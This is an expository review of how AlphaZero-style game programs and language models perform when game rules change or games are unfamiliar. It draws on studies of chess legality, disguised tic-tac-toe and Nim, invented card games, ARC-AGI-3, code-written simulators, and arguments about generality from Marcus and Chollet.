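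The ban on passing is the closest these experiments come to a rule change. The program applied it only after the search had finished, so neither the network nor the search took it into account. KataGo still won 46% of its games against the unrestricted version, but an opponent that targeted its weakness could make it lose games it had been winning. Matches between ordinary players would not reveal a fault of this kind in a network carried over to a new variant.

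A better test would be to train one adversary against the network under the old rules and another under the new ones, then compare how much computation each needed to start winning. For programs that can make illegal moves, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) suggests a check that needs less computation. It describes an attacker that always picks the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply, which would quickly expose a player still following the old rules.

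## Language models playing unfamiliar and altered games

A language model reads the rules of a game as text, so anyone can change a rule by rewriting a sentence, without editing a simulator or adding outputs to a network. The model may not follow the new rule, however, or play well under it.

In an early test, reported in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess, then asked GPT-4 and other models whether short openings were legal. GPT-4 was much less accurate than with the ordinary set-up, although every piece still moved in the usual way.

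GPT-4 is now several generations old. Later models are much better at following written rules and at playing games they have not seen, but recent studies give very different impressions of how good they are.

### Unusual chess positions

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, kept the ordinary rules and changed how familiar the positions were. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds:

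- Common positions appear at least 1,000 times in a database of master games.
- Unusual positions come from ten random legal moves by each side and do not appear in the database.
- Random-looking positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received the position in standard notation and had to name the strongest move, without a list of legal moves. The table shows how often the models gave an illegal move when they did little or no reasoning first.

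| Model | Released | Illegal moves, all positions | Illegal moves, random-looking positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2023 | 74.7% | At least 70% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 41.5% | At least 70% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 33.8% | At least 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 20.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30.4% | 72.0% |

In common positions, Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves only 0.2% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 2.2%. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who had fully learned them should not break them more often on a strange board. The small transformer trained only on chess did better on strange boards, making legal moves 90.2% of the time in positions full of extra knights.

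Some of these errors came from answers that were not properly written moves, which the team also counted as illegal. Such answers made up 14.4% of Claude's total and nearly half of its illegal moves. The other models rarely had this problem, and the overall pattern was the same when the team read each model's move from a second notation in the same answer.

Pleiss and colleagues measured move quality by centipawn loss, which is Stockfish's estimate of how much a move worsens the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and gave that score to every illegal move. The next table compares GPT-5 at minimal and moderate reasoning settings. The approximate figures were calculated from the averages and percentages the team reported.

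| Positions | Average loss, minimal reasoning | Average loss, moderate reasoning | Tokens per position, moderate reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | About 51 | 12 | 3,400 |
| Unusual | About 490 | About 72 | 11,800 |
| Random-looking | About 850 | 299 | 17,000 |

Reasoning also reduced illegal moves. Even so, a loss of 299 is like giving away a knight or bishop on every move.

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorized, because each 1,000 tokens of reasoning removed 22.5% of the loss in common positions but only 3.8% in random-looking ones. Their figures don't support such a strong conclusion. Reasoning cut the loss by about 77% in common positions and 65% in random-looking ones, not a large difference, and the random-looking positions improved the most in centipawns. The gain per token is lower there partly because GPT-5 used five times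 as many tokens, just as a person would probably spend longer on a strange position.

The random-looking positions may also be harder in themselves. Leela Chess Zero, with two seconds per position, had an average loss of 4 in its best set of positions and 54 in its worst. It made no illegal moves, but comparing the language models with it on this measure is unfair because Leela's program only considers legal moves.

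These results suggest that in ordinary chess, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning plays well-known openings about as well as a strong human player. Openings are the easiest part of chess to memorize, so this doesn't make it a strong player overall. Its average loss of 72 in unusual positions is in the range that Pleiss and colleagues call noticeable mistakes.

The comparison between companies used the lowest reasoning setting for every model, so it measures how well the models answer with very little reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since. The study changed no rules, so a model could do badly in it and still adapt well to chess without castling.

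### Working out positions from written rules

General game playing is an older research field in which a program receives the rules of a game only when it is about to play. The rules are written in a formal language as short logical statements, such as one specifying that a square becomes empty when a piece moves off it.

In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four language models the rules of 35 games in this form. The models had to work out what the rules allow and what happens after a move, but did not have to play well. A program checked their answers. The team also disguised the games by replacing names such as "cell" and "capture".

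The table shows how often the strongest model and one of the weaker ones gave a completely correct answer.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Give the position after one move | 95.6% | 80.6% |
| List every legal move | 83.9% | 71.1% |
| Give the position after five moves | 73.4% | 38.9% |
| The same, with random strings as names | 64.3% | 7.9% |
| The same, with "term1", "term2" and so on as names | 58.3% | 8.3% |
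| The same, with unrelated words as names | 52.3% | 1.4% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the effect of the disguise mild. This is fair for the Gemini models if partly correct answers get partial credit. By that measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro even improved slightly when random strings replaced the names. But a single misplaced piece can ruin a plan in a real game, and GPT-OSS 120B rarely got the whole position right without the familiar names.

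Gemini 2.5 Pro performed worst when the labels were unrelated words. Unlike a random string, a word such as "chair" has a meaning that conflicts with its role in the game.

Results for single games were erratic. In checkers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct position after five moves in 65% of tests with the original names and 90% with "term1" and "term2". In chess, its accuracy fell from 65% to 55%. These scores seem to come from about 20 tests per game, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

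The games included several versions of checkers, two of them on small boards. The written rules for these two list both light and dark squares at the start but carry only the dark squares over to later positions. The models often kept the light squares in their answers, which makes sense for a real board but is wrong under the rules as written.

A trading game called farmers had a similar problem. Common sense suggests that a player who acquires one kind of goods loses any other kind they were holding, but the rules left this out. The Gemini models applied the missing rule anyway when working out positions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so without comment, although it identified the omission when the researchers asked it directly whether the rules contained mistakes.

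Removing a familiar rule could lead to the same mistake. Even when the prompt states that castling is illegal, a language model might still produce a plan that includes castling a few moves later. An AlphaZero network trained under the old rules has a different problem, because its simulator would never let it castle, but its value estimates might still include the benefit of being able to.

### Familiar games in disguise

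In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had language models play complete games and checked their moves against perfect play. Their main experiment used tic-tac-toe, which ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake.

One of their disguises turns tic-tac-toe into a game about numbers. Two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because the numbers can be arranged in a grid with rows 2, 7, 6; 9, 5, 1; and 4, 3, 8. Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do, so claiming a number is the same as marking its square.

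This arrangement is a magic square, a well-known puzzle, so a model may recognise it. A harder version adds 5 to every number and makes the target 30. Another presents the game as a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps, in which each player claims jump lengths that the other can no longer use.

The table shows how often each model chose a perfect move over 100 games against a perfect opponent. It leaves out positions where every move was equally good.

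| Model | Ordinary tic-tac-toe | Magic square | Magic square plus 5 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 100% | 93.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 100% | 98.6% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 84.4% |

Disguising the game made little difference to the top three models in the table, but two of the smaller models played much worse in the river story. Rada and Lisý's conclusion that performance is largely unaffected is therefore too broad.

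The strong models needed extra reasoning to cope with the disguise. GPT-5.4 used about 800 tokens per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 3,600 in the river story, while GLM-5.2 used 3,800 and 13,900, respectively.

Rada and Lisý also counted how often the models named the original game in summaries of their reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro named tic-tac-toe in 98% of its river-story summaries, so it could have used its memory of the game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named it in only 26% of its summaries for the magic square plus 5, yet 99.1% of its moves were perfect. It may have recognised the game without mentioning it, but its good play probably did not depend entirely on recalling tic-tac-toe positions.

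The models played Nim even better. Rada and Lisý used heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 and the rule that whoever takes the last counter loses. The three strongest models played the ordinary game perfectly, and the other six chose a perfect move at least 95.5% of the time. In the hardest disguise, where players add counters until the heaps reach fixed sizes, every model still scored at least 91%.

AlphaZero-style agents have trouble with Nim because they have to discover its parity rule from the results of games. Language models have probably read about the rule and only need to apply it. Nim with four small heaps is also an easy case.

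The results were very different in Connect Four, even though the game was not disguised. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each played ten games against a plain Monte Carlo search, which used 5,000 simulations per move and no neural network, and won none. On average, they made about ten moves before losing, while a perfectly played game lasts 41 moves, counting both players'. The models chose their moves directly, unlike systems in which a language model writes a program to play for it. All three beat a random player in every game, so they could clearly apply the rules.

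### Card games made for the test

Tic-tac-toe, Nim and Connect Four are well known, so language models' training data probably includes a lot about them. For *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new two-player card games, each with a rulebook, to test models on games that could not have been in their training data. The games resemble poker and combine betting with other actions, such as looking at an opponent's card, bidding in an auction or swapping a card.

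In one of the 50 selected games, the deck has eight cards and each player holds three. Some hands let a player secretly look at one of the opponent's cards. Between two rounds of betting, each player can take another look, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. A hand scores the sum of its ranks, but a pair of jacks adds 3 points and each king subtracts 3, so habits from poker could mislead a player.

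Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches, each consisting of a single deal. At every turn, a model received the rules, the information it was allowed to see and a list of legal actions. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, though its lead over the next three models was too small to be certain.

A ranking doesn't show how close the best player is to perfect play. The team therefore solved 27 of the games, meaning that they calculated an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing their own. For 24 of these games, they scored every decision by its regret:

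regret = V(best action) − V(chosen action)

Here V is the average number of chips the player would gain from an action if both sides played the rest of the deal at equilibrium. If calling a bet gains 2 chips on average and folding loses 3, calling has zero regret and folding has a regret of 5. When two actions are equally good, both have zero regret.

GPT-6 Astra chose a zero-regret action in 99.1% of its decisions. Many of these decisions were easy, since even the weakest models scored 89% on the easiest third of the games. But the weakest models scored 69% on the hardest third, while GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98.6% at every level of difficulty.

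However, Shadarevian and colleagues could score decisions in only two of the 16 hardest games. Most of the unsolved games are too large to solve on one computer, and merely sampling one of the hardest turns up millions of different situations. The only practical way to test models on such games is to have them play each other. GPT-6 Astra may play them nearly perfectly too, but nobody has measured this.

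A player can also have zero regret and still be exploitable. At equilibrium a player sometimes has to choose at random, for instance so that the opponent can't tell a bluff from a strong hand. GPT-6 Astra usually gave the same answer every time it faced the same decision. Each answer had zero regret, but an opponent who knew its habits could win about 0.02 chips per deal from it.

Equilibrium play does not always win the most chips either. In one three-card game, whoever holds the queen has to reveal it, so an opponent who bets must have the jack or the king. At equilibrium, that opponent always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13. GPT-6 Astra worked out this strategy and bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every time. GPT-6 Astra lost six chips on each bluff and finished below average in that game.

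Shadarevian and colleagues found good evidence that the models' ranking reflects a broader skill than knowledge of poker. They measured how far each game was from two simple forms of poker. After they allowed for the games' complexity, this distance had no clear effect on the gap between strong and weak models. They also had ten of the models play six games of other kinds, including a board game with hidden areas, a market and a contract negotiation. The models finished in nearly the same order as before, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would be an identical order. This doesn't show how well any model plays the six games compared with perfect play.

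### Games without stated rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come with no instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which develops tests of how efficiently AI systems learn new tasks, launched it in March 2026. The player sees a 64×64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. The player must work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

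The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried not to copy existing video games. They also checked that the games differed from one another, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula. A level that a player completes earns this much credit:

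credit = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the player took. An unfinished level earns no credit. The credits are averaged with more weight on later levels, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. A player's score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

Suppose a game has six levels, with weights that add up to 21. A player who completes the first three as efficiently as people scores 6/21, or 29%. If the player takes twice as many actions, the score falls to 7%. A player who completes only the first level and takes five times as many actions as people scores 0.2%. A player who scores below 1% may therefore have made some progress, but has solved very little efficiently.

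People could solve every game. At the launch, every leading model scored below 1%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to Research & Development World. The leading models have since caught up:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's adapter | 99.9% |
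| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*. Smaller models remain far behind, and Claude Haiku 5.5, tested in October, scored only 2.82%.

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra show how much the software around a model can affect its results. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that OpenAI's adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations so that they still fit. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 also needed such an adapter for its perfect score.

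An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, benefited from the same idea. Keeping its reasoning and shortening its conversations tripled its score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A player that keeps forgetting what it has worked out about a game has to keep relearning the rules. With the changes, the model solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

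Research & Development World reports that, in a run at maximum effort with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed.

Developers may have trained their newer models on similar puzzles, which would make the games more familiar than they look. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects this happened with its two earlier tests. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the correct number for each colour in those puzzles although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. For ARC-AGI-3, 25 games are public, and the leaderboard uses 55 others that the foundation keeps private. Practice on similar games could help a model with the private ones too, but it would still have to work out the rules of each game.

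### What accounts for the different results

Much of the disagreement comes from the age of the models tested. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months. The chess study's newest model dates from February 2026, and the general game playing study used older models, so neither study is good evidence of what the best models can do now.

Age explains only part of the results, because GPT-5.4's performance varied widely between games. It scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 at launch and won none of its ten Connect Four games, but it came second among the twelve models in the card games and played Nim perfectly.

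The length of the games is one likely reason. GPT-6 Astra made about three decisions per deal in the card games, while a perfectly played game of Connect Four requires at least 20 moves from each player. If a player chooses correctly 95% of the time and each choice is independent, it makes three decisions without a mistake 86% of the time, but 20 decisions only 36% of the time. One mistake in Connect Four can lose the game against an opponent that searches thousands of lines of play.

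Results also depend on how much a model reasons. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, GPT-5 mini chose a perfect move 75.8% of the time at its low reasoning setting and 92.2% at its high one. Pleiss and colleagues compared models from different companies at their lowest reasoning settings, while Shadarevian and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra at a high one. The card-game players, unlike the chess players, also chose from a list of legal actions, so they could hardly break the rules by accident.

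The studies also made games unfamiliar in different ways:

| Study | What was unfamiliar |
|---|---|
| Pleiss and colleagues | The positions |
| Rada and Lisý | The wording |
| Świechowski and colleagues | The wording, and some of the games |
| Shadarevian and colleagues | The whole game |
| ARC Prize | The whole game, with no rules given |

Rewording a familiar game does not change the best moves, so a model that recognises the game can translate the position and play as usual. In a newly invented game, the model has to find a strategy, but it has no old one to interfere. Changing one rule of a familiar game is a different test, because the model has learned a great deal about the game and some of what it learned no longer applies.

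Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models that kind of test in 2023. The later studies do not measure how much playing strength a current model loses when one rule of a familiar game changes. A model that can work out an ARC-AGI-3 game from scratch should be able to cope with a ban on castling. But a completely unfamiliar game is much less likely to reveal the error the Gemini models made in farmers, where they followed a rule that the game did not have.

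## Language models that write or call a specialised player

A language model can write a program that plays the game, or call a network that already plays well, instead of choosing every move itself. Writing a program is attractive when the rules change because the model can turn the new rules into a simulator, which a search algorithm can then use to look ahead.

### From written rules to a player

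Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, tested this method at Google DeepMind. A code world model is a simulator that a language model has written as a program. Their system builds and uses one in four steps:

1. The system plays five games with random moves and records every position, legal move and result.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the rules and the recorded games. It then writes Python functions that list the legal moves, return the position after a move, and score a finished game.
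3. The system turns each recorded move into a test of the code. When a test fails, Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the error message and revises the code, until every test passes or the budget of 500 attempts runs out.
4. A Monte Carlo tree search uses the finished simulator to choose moves, with 1,000 simulations per move.

The search has no trained network. To evaluate a new position, it normally plays on from there ten times with random moves and averages the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro can also write a formula that estimates the value of a position. There are no correct values to test the formulas against, so the system holds a tournament between several of them and keeps the best. Formulas helped in only two of the ten games in the study.

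After a rule change, the procedure starts again from the new rules. It doesn't use priors or value estimates from the old game, which are the main problem with an old AlphaZero network. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) points out that search can begin immediately, without training, as long as the code is correct.

### Results on known and invented games

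Lehrach and colleagues invented four of their ten games so that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have learned them in training. One is a form of chess on a 5×5 board, in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general. The general moves one square in a straight line or two squares sideways, and the infantry can step backwards.

Five of the games have no hidden information. On 10,000 moves from new games, the simulators made no errors in four of them and were right 99.93% of the time in the fifth, backgammon. The 5×5 chess simulator took about five calls to the language model.

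The next table shows the search's results in 200 games against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, and in another 200 against the same kind of search running on the game's real code.

| Game | Wins, draws, losses against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wins by forfeit | Wins, draws, losses against search with the real code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5, 195, 0 | 0 | 0, 200, 0 |
| Connect Four | 200, 0, 0 | 3 | 97, 0, 103 |
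| Backgammon | 200, 0, 0 | 200 | 15, 0, 185 |
| Four in a row on a 6×6 board (new) | 182, 1, 17 | 0 | 125, 0, 75 |
| 5×5 chess (new) | 200, 0, 0 | 189 | 67, 73, 60 |

A player forfeited by making an illegal move or failing to produce one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no list of legal moves. Its 5×5 chess results therefore mostly show that it failed to produce legal moves, and only 11 of the 200 games are evidence about strategy. The 6×6 game is better evidence that search helps, because Gemini 2.5 Pro never forfeited and still lost 91% of its games. Newer models that chose their own moves also failed to beat a plain search in Connect Four.

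Backgammon is the odd result in the last column. Lehrach and colleagues report that the search with the written simulator lost 185 of 200 backgammon games, yet they describe the two searches as similarly good in every game. They don't explain these losses. The simulator's rare errors are one possible cause.

Games with hidden cards were harder because Gemini 2.5 Pro also had to write code that guesses what the player cannot see. In gin rummy, the code still failed about a fifth of its tests after 500 attempts, perhaps because the scoring has several stages. The resulting player forfeited 94% of its games against the search that used the game's real code. In Hand of War, one of the invented games, the player that used generated code lost 118 of 200 games to Gemini 2.5 Pro, including 50 by forfeit.

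### When the tests miss a rule

Random games are a poor source of tests for a rule that matters mainly in good play. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, showed this by adding a rule to 5×5 chess that gives the win to the player with more material if the game reaches its move limit. The rule decides only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent programs.

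A simulator without this rule can pass every test if the rule doesn't decide any of the sample games. The simulator was also correct on at least 98% of the positions that its search visited. But that search scored only 40.4% over 4,800 games against a search with the full rules, while two searches with the full rules scored about 50% against each other.

Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm:

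expected harm = cost × (1 − r)^N

Here r is the chance that a random game triggers the missing rule, N is the number of sample games, and the cost is the score a player loses by not knowing the rule, which is about 9 percentage points in this case. With five sample games, as in the DeepMind study, the tests have an 88% chance of missing this rule. With 100 games, the chance falls to 8%.

Catching the error does not fix it, however. GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of it wrote correct code for the rules they were given, but neither worked out the missing rule from examples, even when Aguilar Martín chose examples that showed it. Completing the written rules fixed the error. This is easy for a variant with a full rulebook, but someone describing a new form of chess may well leave out rules that every chess player knows.

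Better sample games would at least reveal the problem. In a small game with hidden information, faulty code passed a test on 2,000 random games but failed when Aguilar Martín replaced one of them with a game played by a competent program. That program already had the correct rules, so a developer with a new game would need another source of good play, such as games between people.

### Writing down rules learned from play

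The agent in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) starts with no written rules and knows only which actions it can take. Before each move, a language model predicts in words what every action would do, then picks the one with the best predicted result. Between games, it reviews what happened and rewrites its list of rules and its notes on strategy. The researchers also updated the model's weights according to whether it won.

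The agent solved up to 54% of games in Minesweeper, 84% in Sokoban and 97% in Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a grid without falling into holes. An untrained version of the same model solved only 26% of Minesweeper games, even with the real rules. That comparison mixes the benefits of the written rules and of training. A fairer test removed only the rule-writing step, and the Minesweeper success rate stayed low throughout training.

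These are well-known single-player puzzles, so the model may have partly recognised the rules from its training text. A person can read and correct the agent's rules, which is impossible with the weights of an AlphaZero network. But the rules are prose, not a program, so the language model has to apply them correctly at every step, and no search can run thousands of simulations with them.

### Coding agents and changed rules

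A coding agent can also decide what kind of player to write. In *CATArena*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs to play chess, Texas Hold'em poker, gomoku and bridge, then had the programs play each other. Six of the agents had the same basic tools but each used a different language model.

The team repeated the experiment with altered rules. The chess variant combined Chess960 with changes to how pieces move, and the poker variant removed some cards and reversed the ranking of hands. In chess, a program's score is its average result against the other five, with 1 for a win and 0.5 for a draw. In poker, it is the share of tournaments won. These are the scores of the agents' first attempts:

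| Language model | Chess | Altered chess | Failed moves in altered chess | Poker | Altered poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0% | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 21% | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.00 |

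The rankings changed a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from first to third in chess, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose to first. In poker, GPT-5 went from third to a clear first.

Fu and colleagues think the variants separate models that reason from those that rely on memorised strategies, but broken code explains part of the change. Doubao's program ran without errors in ordinary chess but failed on every move in the variant, so it conceded its games. In a second group, made up of the best of the basic agents and four commercial coding tools, none of the chess programs failed under either set of rules, and their ranking hardly changed.

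Luck affects the rankings too. When the team repeated the first round four times, Gemini 2.5 Pro's place in ordinary chess typically varied by about one position. The scores also cannot measure how much a rule change weakened the programs, because the programs only played each other and the average chess score is always 0.5. Matches against a fixed opponent would help, and Fairy-Stockfish could be that opponent for many chess variants.

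The agents then revised their programs over several rounds, after reading the game records and their rivals' code. In ordinary chess, the programs of five of the six agents tended to get worse.

### Strong evaluation still takes training

In a separate test, Fu and colleagues asked agents to train a neural network for each game. The agents had to generate the data, design the network, train it on a GPU and use it to play. Most trained simple networks briefly, and some submitted networks with random weights. These entries did much worse than the programs with handwritten strategies. The agents all used language models from 2025, so this is weak evidence about whether a current agent could build a full AlphaZero-style training pipeline.

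Writing the rules as code takes little time or money compared with learning which positions are good. The five basic agents that wrote working programs for ordinary chess each took between two and ten minutes, and Aguilar Martín spent about $2 on language models for all the experiments.

In a small game, a program can manage without knowing how to judge positions, because random games played from a position give a rough idea of who is winning. In go on a 19×19 board, 1,000 simulations allow fewer than three for each possible first move, and random games give very little information about good play. A formula for judging positions could help, but a language model writing one might rely on knowledge from the original game, such as piece values that no longer hold.

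The alternative is to train a network inside the new simulator. Lehrach and colleagues did this with PPO, using 10 million moves against an opponent that played at random. In 5×5 chess, the trained network played without search and lost 192 of 200 games to the tree search. It would probably have learned more from self-play, but self-play can take a lot of computation even for a small game such as WallGo.

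### Queen, a language model that reads a chess network

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, October 2026) describes Queen, a system built at Princeton by connecting a small language model to a Leela Chess Zero network. The Leela network processes the position, and added layers pass its internal numbers to the language model, which recommends a move and explains it. Queen does no tree search when it plays. It starts with strong evaluation but has no simple way to take in new rules.

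The researchers first trained the added layers on questions about positions, such as which pieces can give check. They then trained Queen further in seven rounds. In each round, Queen explained the position after each of three promising moves, another language model combined these explanations into one explanation of the original position, and Queen trained on the result. Stockfish helped filter out examples with bad moves.

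Queen reached a rating of 2,697 on Lichess's scale, compared with 2,201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2,071 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The median grandmaster on Lichess has a blitz rating of 2,730. Each model's rating is based on only 32 games.

Early in training, before the seven rounds, the version with the Leela network rated 1,782 and a version without it rated 514. Comparing 514 with the later rating of 2,697 would exaggerate the network's contribution. 514 also appears to be the lowest possible rating, since Bhaskar and colleagues gave it to another model that lost all 32 of its games. A version that kept the network but skipped the training questions also rated 514, so the language model had to learn how to interpret the network.

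In 1,000 positions with at least five reasonable choices, Queen picked a different move from the Leela network 53.8% of the time, so it doesn't simply copy Leela. But its knowledge comes from ordinary chess at every stage, including the training questions about legal moves and Stockfish's evaluations.

How well Queen would play after a rule change probably depends on the rule. Queen's input notation records which castling rights remain, so a user could mark castling as unavailable from the start. Positions without castling rights are common in ordinary games, so Queen might handle them well. But the notation cannot express that pawns may move sideways or that stalemate wins. Queen does not search, so it could not discover the consequences of such rules and would most likely keep recommending moves for ordinary chess.

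Bhaskar and colleagues tested Queen only under the ordinary rules, and there appears to be no published test on a variant. The closest evidence is that a chess transformer, which Mészáros and colleagues tested without search, did worse in Chess960 and Horde tournaments than in standard chess. To adapt Queen fully, developers would need a chess network trained under the new rules and would then have to repeat much of the language training. A match without castling would need no retraining and would show how much of Queen's strength remains under the mildest kind of rule change.

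## What the results say about claims of generality

Researchers argued about what AlphaZero meant for general intelligence before anyone had tested most of these programs under changed rules. Several of their arguments depend on premises that can be checked against the later experiments.

### The claim of a general algorithm

Silver and colleagues ended their 2018 paper by calling AlphaZero a step towards "a general game-playing system that can learn to master any game". Their evidence for this claim about a general method came from three games. A year earlier, they had claimed superhuman performance in "many challenging domains". They changed "domains" to "games" in the 2018 abstract, which fits the evidence better.

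The three games are a harder test of generality than they may seem. AlphaZero's network design came from go, where the rules are the same all over the board and depend on neighbouring points. The design also worked for chess, where a pawn may advance two squares only from its starting rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. In go, AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected the board to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero did without this shortcut and still won most of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

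The method later worked on nine altered forms of chess, but small agents trained in the same way could only guess when playing Nim with seven heaps, so the goal of mastering "any game" has not yet been met. Plaat more cautiously describes such programs as having "one kind of intelligence", the kind that two-player strategy games require.

### What the programmers built in

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, replied mainly to the earlier AlphaGo Zero paper, which said that the program had started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote the abilities of any person, animal or machine as a function of four things:

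cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

- a is the set of algorithms it starts with.
- r is the set of formats in which it represents things from the start.
- k is its built-in knowledge.
- e is its experience.

A true blank slate would have no built-in representations or knowledge and hardly any built-in algorithms. DeepMind's programmers gave their go program tree search, convolutional layers, the shape of the board and the rules. Marcus points out that DeepMind's earlier Atari program was closer to a blank slate, because it had no tree search and received only the screen, the score and a list of joystick actions. He concludes that the go results show the value of building in the right things.

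The evidence on tree search supports Marcus, since AlphaGo Zero's rating fell by more than 2,100 points without it. Built-in rules turned out to matter less. Marcus expected that a program for both Atari and board games would need more built-in machinery than a program for only one of them, but MuZero played both by searching with a model of the game that it had learned.

A method can also have a lot built in and still be general. Tree search works for many games, so building it in limits the method little. The limiting parts are those someone has to rewrite for each game, such as the simulator and the network's input format. Marcus objected that AlphaZero depended entirely on people for this work. Language models can now do some of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, turned written rules into simulators for new games.

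Marcus also suggested how far AlphaZero's abilities would extend, and later experiments have tested some of his suggestions.

| Marcus in 2018 | Later results |
|---|---|
| A new board size might require retraining from scratch | AlphaGo Zero's design has this problem, but one KataGo network plays on many sizes |
| So might a new goal, such as trying to lose | A Hex network lost every game of misère Hex at first, but after fine-tuning it beat a network trained only on misère Hex |
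| There was no evidence that AlphaZero could transfer learning between games | Fine-tuning usually worked between variants of a game, though in much smaller networks |
| The method may well suffice for two-player games without chance or hidden information | It worked for altered chess but not for larger games of Nim |

Marcus was right that a trained network can't simply switch to a new goal, but he was too pessimistic about the need to retrain it from scratch. On Nim, in the last row, he was if anything too generous to AlphaZero, because he thought the method could handle that kind of game.

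### Skill that developers can buy

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) makes a different objection, which would apply even to a program with nothing built in. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and could probably have learned many other things. Chollet argues that this inference fails for machines, because developers can give them skill through built-in knowledge or enormous amounts of training data.

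His extreme example is a program that stores a vast number of situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With enough examples, it could play any video game, but it would handle only situations that closely resemble those examples.

KataGo must do more than recall positions from its training. Its 106 million training games contain about 32 billion positions, even at 300 moves per game, while the number of possible go positions is around 10^172, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. It plays well in positions it has never seen because it has learned which positions to treat as similar.

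The lowest level on Chollet's scale of generalization is local generalization, in which a system handles new cases of a kind that its training covered densely. Broad generalization means handling situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen, across a wide category of related tasks. Extreme generalization extends to entirely new kinds of task. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, which were rare in its training, is what we would expect from a system that generalizes locally.

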